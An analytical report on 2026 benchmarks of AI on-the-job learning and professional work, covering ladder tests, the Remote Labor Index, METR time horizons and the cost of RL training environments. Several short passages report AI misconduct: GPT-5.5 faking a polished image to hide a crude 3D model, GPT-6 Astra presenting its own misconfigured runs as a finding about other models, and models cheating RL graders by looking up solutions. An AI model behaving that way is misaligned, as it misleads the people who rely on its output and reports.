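*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests agents on longer pieces of professional work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks covering 89 roles, and each task is a series of five assignments in the same job. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor core. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, then tests a faulty counter, adapts a fix, prepares a security review and finally writes a notice to customers about chips already sold. Later assignments draw on earlier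 ones, and the agent must pass each assignment before seeing the next.

The best system, Claude Code with the Opus 5 model, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. In that run, an agent that failed a level was told which broad category of requirement it had missed and could submit once more. With one attempt and no feedback, the figures were 42.2% and 20.0%.

The published pass rate counts levels that an agent never reaches as failures, so it can only fall from one level to the next. For Opus 5, it drops from 86% at the first level to 23% at the fifth. The pass rate among only the tasks that reached each level does not show the agent getting steadily worse.

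| Level | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that passed it | Pass rate among those that reached it | Average number of requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% | 18.7 |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% | 22.1 |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% | 25.8 |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% | 30.9 |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 36.8 |

There is no steady decline after the first level. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each level would finish 24% of the ladders (0.75^5), almost exactly what Opus 5 achieved. The fall in the published rate therefore does not prove that the agent failed to learn.

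The steadier pass rates don't prove that the agent learned, either. A task reaches level five only if the agent has already handled it well four times, so those tasks are probably easier for it than the average task. But the assignments also get more demanding. A submission must meet every requirement to pass, and the average number of requirements nearly doubles from level one to level five. An agent that met each requirement 99% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 83% of first levels but only 69% of fifth levels. The first effect raises pass rates at later levels and the second lowers them, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the agent learned.

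Zhao and colleagues say that a matched run is still needed that resets the agent's memory to its starting state before each task. That comparison, like the one in *Continual Learning Bench*, would show what an agent carries over from one ladder to the next. To measure learning within a ladder, testers could compare an agent that had worked its way up to level four with a fresh agent that starts there with the necessary files. The benchmark already allows starts at any level.

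The ladders show that success on the first assignment may be a poor predictor of success on the rest. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, in a harness called Hermes-Agent, passed 74% of first levels, while GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 65%. But Qwen completed all five levels of three tasks, while Sol did so for 21. Learning might explain the difference, but so might Sol's greater reliability on long lists of requirements.

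The harness also made a large difference. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with another harness, OpenClaw. A harness determines how an agent plans and uses tools as well as what it remembers, so this gap doesn't measure memory alone.

The CL-bench benchmark is easy to confuse with both of these, particularly because *Continual Learning Bench* uses the same abbreviation. CL-bench tests whether a model can apply new rules, procedures or data from documents it is given, so it doesn't show whether a system gets better over a series of assignments.

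### Do saved skills add to saved history?

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested skill libraries on 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work). The tasks ran roughly from easy to hard, so that later ones could reuse skills from earlier ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise a skill. Carrying skills forward raised the average score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, compared with starting afresh on each task.

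To find out how much the skills themselves contributed, the researchers also ran GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 through three of the fields with the history and feedback but no skill library. Agents that started afresh scored 0.469 on average, and those with history and feedback scored 0.585. Adding the skill library did not improve the average, which was 0.582. By the formula used earlier, history and feedback closed about 22% of the gap to a perfect score, which is close to the better results on *Continual Learning Bench*.

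Agents with skills usually did better than agents without them on questions with one exact answer, but worse on open-ended questions. A written procedure is useful when the next task needs the same steps, but it can keep the agent using an old approach when the task calls for judgement. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the main test, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but reused them less often. Guan and colleagues think it saved many narrow procedures without combining them into general ones.

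Some of the improvement may be fairly shallow. On exact-answer healthcare questions, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 32% to 86% correct with history and feedback. The model seems unlikely to have learned that much medicine from fewer than 100 tasks. Working out what form of answer the marker wanted could explain a good part of the jump. New employees also have to learn how their manager likes things done, but that knowledge wouldn't help them with a different manager.

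### A faster start with a similar result

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing small machine-learning research projects. Each agent had 30 minutes per project to build a model that predicted hidden data well. The projects came in series of three to five that shared a feature, such as the underlying dataset or the kind of electricity record. In one run the agent kept its session and files from project to project, and in the other it started each project afresh.

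The researchers measured speed by tracking the best solution found so far and averaging its score over the 30 minutes. Suppose two agents both end up with a solution that scores 0.80, but one finds it after six minutes and the other after 15. The first has the solution for 24 of the 30 minutes, so its speed score is 0.80 × 24/30 = 0.64. The second's is 0.80 × 15/30 = 0.40, which is 0.24 lower.

| Agent's model | Speed gain from kept experience (points) | Gain in final result (points) |
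|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

With experience, all five agents found good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet finished with clearly better ones. A quarter of the way through a project, agents with experience scored an average of 24 points higher than those without. By the deadline, the difference was 1.2 points. Most of the advantage came from producing a first working solution earlier or producing a better one. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for both, none of the agents improved its solution faster with experience than without it.

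So these agents learned how to get started, which is part of learning a job and helps most when time is short, but they did not otherwise become better researchers. Opus 5 and Sol may have had little left to learn, because they had the best final results even without experience. Three to five half-hour projects also give an agent little to learn from. The researchers ran one agent three times, but every other comparison rests on a single pair of runs.

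A further test used written notes alone, to check whether their content mattered. Before each project in a series on energy data, a fresh agent received "insight cards" that an agent had written about earlier projects, either from the same series or from an unrelated one. With cards from the same series, three of the four agents produced better first solutions but then searched less efficiently, while Sonnet produced worse first solutions but searched more efficiently. Final results were about the same with either set of cards for three agents, and worse with the same-series cards for Sol. In one case, very specific cards led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model.

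### When notes make the second day worse

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable results. In its benchmark, an agent acts as an intern who must juggle two to six assignments, attend meetings on time and ask simulated colleagues for missing information. In the learning test, the agent worked through one day, received feedback on each checkpoint it had missed and wrote lessons for itself. On the second day it faced the same kinds of assignment with different details.

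GPT-4o's score fell from 0.42 to 0.36 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33. Both improved slightly on hard assignments, by three or four points out of 100, but lost 11 or 12 on easy ones. Fu and colleagues explain that the lessons covered the exact checkpoints an agent had missed on day one, but on day two it often missed different ones. On easy assignments it had made few mistakes to learn from, and the few lessons it wrote could mislead it.

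This is weak evidence about current systems. Both models were old by the time the study appeared, and the researchers compared two different days, so the second day's details may have been harder. Running the second day again without the notes would have shown whether they were.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o human-written hints on some of the hard assignments. Its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83, whereas repeated rounds of learning from its own experience had added only 0.04. The people who wrote the hints knew the assignments in advance, so an agent's notes from the previous day could not be expected to help as much. Still, the result shows that the model was far better at following good advice than at working it out from its own mistakes.

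## Tests of finished professional work

Most tests of professional work give the agent every relevant fact at the start, in a written brief and files, so it has little left to learn on the job. The agent works alone and hands in a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a legal opinion or an animation, which graders then assess. The score measures how well the system does the work on arrival, close to P(0) on the learning curve.

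### GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index

Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of finished professional work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

OpenAI built GDPval around the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. It covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quote for a possible client, using a price list and international standards that the AI has to find online. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie.

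APEX-Agents, made by the company Mercor, tests AI agents on work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The agent works in a deliberately messy set of folders, with duplicate files and material about unrelated clients, and an AI judge checks its answer against a list of facts. Mercor revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the scores may understate how well models would do on a typical day's work in those fields.

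The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that people completed, mostly for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. Most of the projects produced visual or audio work, such as 3D models, video advertisements and architectural plans.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Source of tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder for models | Past projects, mostly freelance |
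| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | AI judge with a list of facts | Experts compare AI and human work |
| Top score in February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The February scores on GDPval and APEX-Agents predate several generations of models, so current systems probably do better. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval includes ties. It beat the professional on 60% of tasks and tied on 14%.

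The human times are rough because freelancers on the RLI reported their own hours, and a few very long projects pull up the average. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. Long projects aren't necessarily worth more than short ones. The average RLI project cost about $630, and two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more.

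GDPval may also get easier over time. More than half of its tasks involve research on the live web, and about 5% are written as if a date that has already passed were still in the future. One requires an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, and an agent can now look up what happened.

### From 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index

RLI evaluators compare the AI's product with the brief and the professional's product, then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they paid for. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

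When the RLI launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Opus 4.6 had raised the record to 4.17% by February 2026. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, slightly higher than the later 15.8%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% on July 6, as did The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That score covered only 218 of the 240 projects, and the worst case, in which Fable 5 failed the other 22, was 14.6%. Both figures fit 35 successes in the first 218 projects. The later 15.8% fits 38 successes out of 240, so Fable 5 probably succeeded on three of the last 22.

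Fable 5 ranks first on the July leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but that leaderboard came too early to include GPT-6 Astra, which may well score higher.

Some of the rise came from better test conditions. In the first evaluations, agents had an hour and up to $30 of computing per project, on machines with little professional software installed. By July they had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor when needed, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. The budget rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more per token. A second agent also reviewed each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, because agents working alone overrated their own work.

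Better models probably account for much of the rise too. Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software than the first agents, but it scored only 3.75%. Fable 5 nearly doubled the score of Opus 4.8 in the same kind of set-up, though with three times the budget. Someone would have to run an older model under the July conditions to separate the two effects properly.

### Tools, eyesight and judges

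A low score on a test like this is poor evidence that a system learns slowly. Scale Labs' analysis of early failures found corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6% of them, and incomplete products, such as cut-off videos, in 35.7%. Amateurish quality was the most common problem, at 45.6%. (Some projects failed in more than one way.)

The available tools explain part of this. Photoshop and Fusion 360, a design program, don't run on the Linux desktop the agents used, so they had to use less capable alternatives. One early harness steered agents towards a video generator that rendered text badly, so every model that used it produced videos with this flaw.

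Models are also still weaker with images than with text. An agent that can't see that a ring's prongs look poorly made won't fix them, even if it would learn quickly from a jeweller who pointed out the problem.

The same weaknesses make AI judges unreliable. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work, and tuned it to match human evaluators on earlier models. It gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human evaluators. It gave Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from human evaluators. In one project, the brief called for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. A judge could miss this kind of problem if it didn't open the 3D file.

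Human grading has limits as well. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate therefore shows little about how well evaluators agree on the few projects that might have passed.

### What a written brief leaves out

A freelancer would normally ask the client questions, send a draft and revise it after feedback. Brand and Burnham point out that none of this happens in the three tests, where the agent gets one fixed prompt and submits one set of files. The tasks also leave out the company policies, procedures and strategy that an employee has to keep in mind. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, but these don't reproduce a firm's history.

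The RLI excludes projects that depend on talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

Each project in the RLI also stands alone, so an agent has no chance to show that it can learn from earlier work for the same client. A jeweller who makes a second ring for the same customer, for example, knows what the customer disliked about the first and can get the second right sooner.

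These omissions make the tests easier than real work in some ways and harder in others. An agent with a complete brief doesn't have to find out what the client wants, but it also can't ask when the brief is ambiguous. However, the missing parts are mostly the ones in which a worker learns something new. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole professions. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, as programmers already do.

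Epoch later ran a test with more context, based on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The models had to gather context and use tools as the staff do. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

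Every one of those pieces of work would still have needed revision or been sent back to its author. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Another task was closer to learning on the job. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts and had to design one in the same style. It produced a cluttered graphic, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one. Fable 5.1 evidently hadn't learned from the examples what to leave out. A better brief might have helped, but a new designer usually works this out by looking at examples. Epoch dropped basic charts from the test because it now partly automates that step with Fable 5.1, which usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

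### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

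To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. With the time measured on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how sharply success falls on longer tasks. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. The model should then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

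The horizon does not measure how long the AI works, and the AI is usually several times faster than a person. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By May 2026, METR could no longer measure reliably above 16 hours with its existing tasks, so it added longer, harder ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models reach up to 27 hours on these tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That is one doubling roughly every four months.

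The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon would become about 12 or 62 hours.

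Doubling the time a task takes people doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

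The method does not work on the RLI, because models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. In July, models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Some of METR's newer tasks require judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful.

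### Newcomers and old hands

METR's human times come from skilled people who had about five years' relevant experience on average but didn't know the projects. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or outside contractor two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster.

For its original time-horizon paper, published in March 2025, METR compared how long contractors and regular maintainers took to resolve the same small number of issues (requests to fix or change something) in one of METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

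Both groups could program, and the main thing the contractors lacked was knowledge of this project, such as where each piece of code was and why earlier developers had written it that way. The ratio is therefore a rough measure of what people gain from experience in a role. It may be too high, because the maintainers might have been better programmers or have thought about some of the issues before they started. A handful of issues from one organisation is too small a sample to establish the size of the effect, but even the low end is large. Work that takes a newcomer ten hours would take a maintainer two hours at a ratio of five, and 33 minutes at a ratio of 18.

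The ratio of a newcomer's time to a maintainer's probably shrinks on longer tasks. Suppose a newcomer needs two hours to learn how a project is organized. A ten-minute fix then takes them two hours and ten minutes, 13 times as long as it takes the maintainer. A 20-hour job takes them 22 hours, only a tenth longer. It would therefore be wrong to divide a 27-hour horizon by 18 and conclude that AI can do only 90 minutes of a maintainer's work.

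An AI agent also starts each of METR's tasks with no experience of the project, so its time horizon can't show whether six months of experience would make the agent several times faster, as it seems to make people.

Missing context may also explain part of a dispute about how far time horizons apply to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal tasks. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam estimates that the best models in September have a horizon of 26.7 hours for an 80% chance of success. The internal figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, so the benchmark estimate is 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam compares the same models, the gaps fall to 33 and 41 times.

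If the internal times refer to experienced staff, we should expect some gap. If knowing the project accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, only a factor of about 2 to 7 of OpenAI's 33 is left to explain, and messier tasks could account for much of that. Tasks that nobody could finish would also make an 80% threshold much harder to reach. If 15% of the internal tasks were impossible as given, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to score 80% overall. Naam is right that people shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can safely hand over, but the gap alone doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly.

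### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists a test of unfamiliar games beside several tests of work, so it seems to allow a check on whether learning quickly and working well are the same ability. If they are, a very large improvement in one should come with a similar improvement in the other. The last column below shows the share of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's score and 100% that Astra closed.

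| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in points | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92.1 | 99.9% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 | 28% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% | 5.7 | 12% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 2.6 | 5% |

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. OpenAI lists Agents' Last Exam among its tests of computer use.

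The table shows that a model can be nearly perfect at working out the rules of new games and still fail most of the tasks on AutomationBench, so results on the games can't replace results on AutomationBench. It is much harder to say how much better Astra is at learning, or how little that helped it at work.

The game scores came from different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which Sol used, so it covered about 60% of the remaining distance. Unlike a work test that counts finished tasks, the games' score also squares action efficiency, which widens the differences between players.

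Sol's score on AutomationBench is also in doubt. According to eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*, which reposts Zapier's results, Sol scored 28.8%. Astra's score is 41.4% in both sources. By Zapier's numbers, Astra gained 12.6 points over Sol instead of 23.3, and closed 18% of the gap between Sol's score and 100%.

The tests also differ in the highest score a system can reach. A perfect ARC-AGI-3 score is possible, since Astra almost got one. Some work tests may contain tasks with faulty instructions or graders who disagree, which would put 100% out of reach and make a small rise more significant than it looks. The 50% on design tasks is especially hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI scores them. If it is the share of head-to-head comparisons Astra won, 50% would mean that Astra matched whatever it competed against.

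The gains don't divide neatly between games and work, either. Elsewhere in the table, Sol scored 0.19 on reading the sheet music of string quartets and Astra scored 0.84. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, Sol scored 22.4% and Astra 64.6%. Astra gained only about one point on BrowseComp, a web research test, but Sol had already reached 90.4%. The music result looks like an improvement in vision. If so, Sol's low score reflected what it could see and had very little to do with how fast it learned.

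Practice could explain other rises in scores. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments". This kind of training improves a system's initial performance on tasks like those it practised, but does not help it learn a different job faster. Hong, Burnham and Bye compare it to coaching a school student for an exam. An employer whose work resembles the practice tasks benefits, but the score is a poor guide to how the system will perform on parts of a job that the developer did not think to simulate.

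Testing a model on new material is one way to check whether its score reflects practice, and OpenAI did this in cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models had been trained on some of these flaws, so it built a second version from 20 flaws in the Chrome browser, all from the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39.0% and Sol's to 5.5%. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, and a limit on the number of steps lowered Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% when it reached the limit less often. Even so, Astra scored several times higher than Sol on the recent flaws, although Sol had seemed nearly as good on the older ones.

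## Fitting a model to a role: records from training and deployment

OpenAI's targeted training of GPT-6 Astra is one part of a longer process that makes a general model useful in a particular role. The process is expensive, but its total cost is a poor measure of how slowly models learn, because much of the money goes to things that a quick human learner would also need.

An experienced analyst who moves to an investment bank from a rival already knows how to build spreadsheet models of mergers and other deals, but she still needs the deal files, the house template and a login. An AI system doing a junior analyst's job there may need those too, and that need is not evidence of how fast it learns. Only the steps that teach it a skill are evidence of slow learning.

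| Step | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Nothing yet, but it decides which skills the model will practise |
| Collecting expert examples | Skill, plus some conventions that a short note could supply |
| Writing scoring rubrics | Skill (a definition of good work to train towards) |
| Building RL environments | Skill (somewhere to practise) |
| Running many attempts per task | Skill |
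| Fine-tuning on one firm's judgements | Skill, but specific to that firm |
| Connecting company data | Local facts |
| Setting permissions and connecting software | Access |
| Checking finished work | Protection against mistakes |

### Teaching the analyst's skills

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the machine-learning researcher and teacher Andrew Ng explains that developers need the early steps because a model trained on the whole public web still struggles to write in styles that many editors could manage, or to use simple websites reliably. To improve it in one niche of finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text on the subject, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. They teach it activities such as using a web browser by building many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng calls the process piecemeal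 but expects it to keep producing rapid progress.

Developers begin by choosing tasks. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI around the start of 2026, interviewed 18 people who build RL environments or train models with them. One founder said that developers look for work that is valuable and easy to measure, which favours office routines such as spreadsheets and expense reports. A banker's merger model qualifies because its answer is a number. Bankers also have to sense when a client is about to walk away from a deal, which is much harder to score.

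The next step is to collect examples from experts. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) described an OpenAI project code-named Mercury, in which more than 100 former investment bankers earned $150 an hour writing prompts and building Excel models of restructurings, stock-market flotations and other deals. Applicants had to pass a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, a test on financial statements and a modelling test. OpenAI expected each contractor to submit about one model a week. A reviewer commented on each model, and the contractor fixed the problems before it went into OpenAI's systems.

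At that rate, 100 contractors would produce 5,200 models a year. Some of what these models contain doesn't take thousands of examples to learn. For example, the contractors had to follow the industry's formatting rules, such as putting percentages in italics, and one sentence in an AI model's input could convey such a rule.

Developers buy data in many fields besides banking. In the June 2026 essay on data for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two companies that recruit experts for this work. He found openings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write template market research. He estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts.

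Experts also write the rubrics, the lists of requirements used for scoring. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* describes a task from the company's APEX-Agents test, which is to work out how much a takeover would raise or lower the buyer's earnings per share. For a bid 10% above the market price, with 15% of the payment in cash, the answer must be 36.83%, and the grader marks that requirement as met or not met. Training tasks can use the same kind of rubric, but such a rubric can't easily reward a spreadsheet for being easy for colleagues to follow. Programming has the same difficulty. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the automatic tests, but some are better designed than others.

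The model then needs somewhere to practise. Barber and Denain describe a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, which bankers use to look up market data, where the model might have to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies. In a copy of Excel, it might have to summarise revenue by region. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee said a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000.

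### Why one task takes so many attempts

Much of the inefficiency comes from the way RL uses each task. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same task many times. In simplified form, the algorithm gives attempt i an advantage equal to its score minus the average score of the group:

advantage_i = r_i − average(r)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in 64 succeeds and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the success has an advantage of 63/64 and each failure has an advantage of −1/64. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

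Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time. With a success rate p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 2% success rate, this chance is 28% for 16 attempts, 73% for 64 and 92% for 128. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer may drop the task for harder ones.

A human trainee is usually told which cell of the spreadsheet was wrong. The algorithm gets only one score for a whole attempt, so it has to find the error by comparing many attempts. Mercury's hypothetical 5,200 tasks, at 128 attempts each, would take about 666,000 attempts. Suppose a human analyst builds two spreadsheet models a week for two years, or about 200. The AI would have practised on about 26 times as many tasks and made more than 3,000 times as many attempts.

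This is evidence of slow learning, but it only shows how much practice developers give a model, which may be more than it needs. Some of the practice is also of poor quality. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many environments are useless because people have an AI write a copy of a website and don't fix the bugs. Models also find ways to cheat, such as looking up the solution, and it takes many rounds of revision to write a grader that stops them.

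Wrong answers in the training data can also make a model look like a slow learner. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm, used RL to train models that turn questions into database queries. It concluded that this kind of training had been limited mainly by errors in the standard training answers. After training on corrected data, its best model beat GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 on a version of the test that experts had checked.

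### What developers spend

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000, enough for one to 13 hours of a Mercury contractor's time. The company Mechanize estimates that developers then spend about $2,400 on computing for each task. At $2,000 per task, 5,200 tasks would cost about $23 million including computing. That is a lot to spend on training one analyst, but if 100,000 bankers used the result, the cost would be about $230 per banker.

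Total spending has grown quickly. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make AI models. In September 2025, Anthropic was reportedly discussing spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year.

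These sums are still small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026. A developer with a budget like that has little reason to economise on tasks, so its spending on them is a poor measure of sample efficiency.

Developers buy data field by field, which is more informative. If practice at mathematics made models good at banking, developers would not need a banking project like Project Mercury. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Some transfer evidently happens, since a researcher recommended tasks that draw on common skills. This fits Ng's description of models that generalise, but less widely than people do.

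### One firm's judgement

A model with an analyst's general skills may still lack the judgement of a particular firm. In June 2026, Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a test of this on six tasks that involve sorting documents for investors. The Decoder reports that in one task, the model had to decide whether a financial article was relevant to an executive.

Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* reports that the fine-tuned model averaged 84.7% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for GPT-5.5, the best off-the-shelf model. The fine-tuned model made about 30% fewer errors than GPT-5.5.

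The researchers had already tried to improve the prompts for the off-the-shelf models, by hand and automatically. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* argues that a prompt conveys only what an expert can put into words, and that the most important judgements are often the hardest to explain. Newer models didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.4 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-5.2 and cost 43% more.

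Labelling the training examples correctly required inside knowledge. PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT* reports that outside contractors first labelled the documents and got many wrong. Bridgewater's investment staff then corrected the disputed cases.

An analyst from another firm would have to learn these preferences too, presumably through corrections from colleagues. The test supports the suspicion that notes can't hold everything learned on a job, but it doesn't compare how many corrections a person and a model would need. The two companies also ran the evaluation themselves, and Thinking Machines Lab had a commercial interest in a good result because it supplied the fine-tuning tool.

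### Connecting the model to the bank

To work inside a bank, the trained model needs the client's accounts, the financial models that colleagues built for earlier deals, and the bank's template. Even a very intelligent new analyst could not guess these local facts, but the model can often use them as soon as they are in its input.

An agent also needs permission to see the bank's files. Banks keep deal teams apart so that one client's confidential plans don't reach a rival's advisers. An agent with access to every file would be a serious liability, however quickly it learned. Someone has to decide which folders it can open, whether it can send email, and who approves its work. Someone also has to connect it to the bank's spreadsheets and market data and set up checks, such as a program that tests whether the balance sheet balances and a review by a senior banker.

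AI companies often send their own engineers to the customer's site to fit a model to a role. In early 2026, OpenAI announced Frontier, an agent platform for businesses, and The Information's *Nvidia and Its AI Customers See Rays of Light After Server Challenges* reported that the company would also hire hundreds of AI consultants to help customers adopt AI.

A large consulting staff is weak evidence of slow learning, because the consultants may be doing installation work. Companies have paid consultants for decades to install accounting software, which doesn't learn. But if an engineer keeps rewriting the instructions because the agent repeats a mistake that a colleague would have corrected once, the engineer is making up for poor learning. Timesheets that separated installation from these repeated corrections would be much more useful than a headcount.

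### How long people take to settle in

New employees also need time to become fully productive, and a common rule of thumb is six months. Like the time needed to deploy an AI agent, this figure includes both setup and learning. A new analyst waits for logins, hunts for files, finds out whom to ask and gets better at the work. If engineers need eight weeks to install an AI agent and a person needs six months to settle in, the two figures don't show which of them learns faster.

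METR's comparison of contractors with regular maintainers comes closer to isolating the effect of local knowledge. It measures how far behind a newcomer starts but doesn't measure how many weeks the newcomer needs to catch up.

A bank could make a fair comparison by giving a new analyst and an AI agent the same files and access on the same day. It would then count the corrections each needed per finished financial model each week and compare how fast the two numbers fell.

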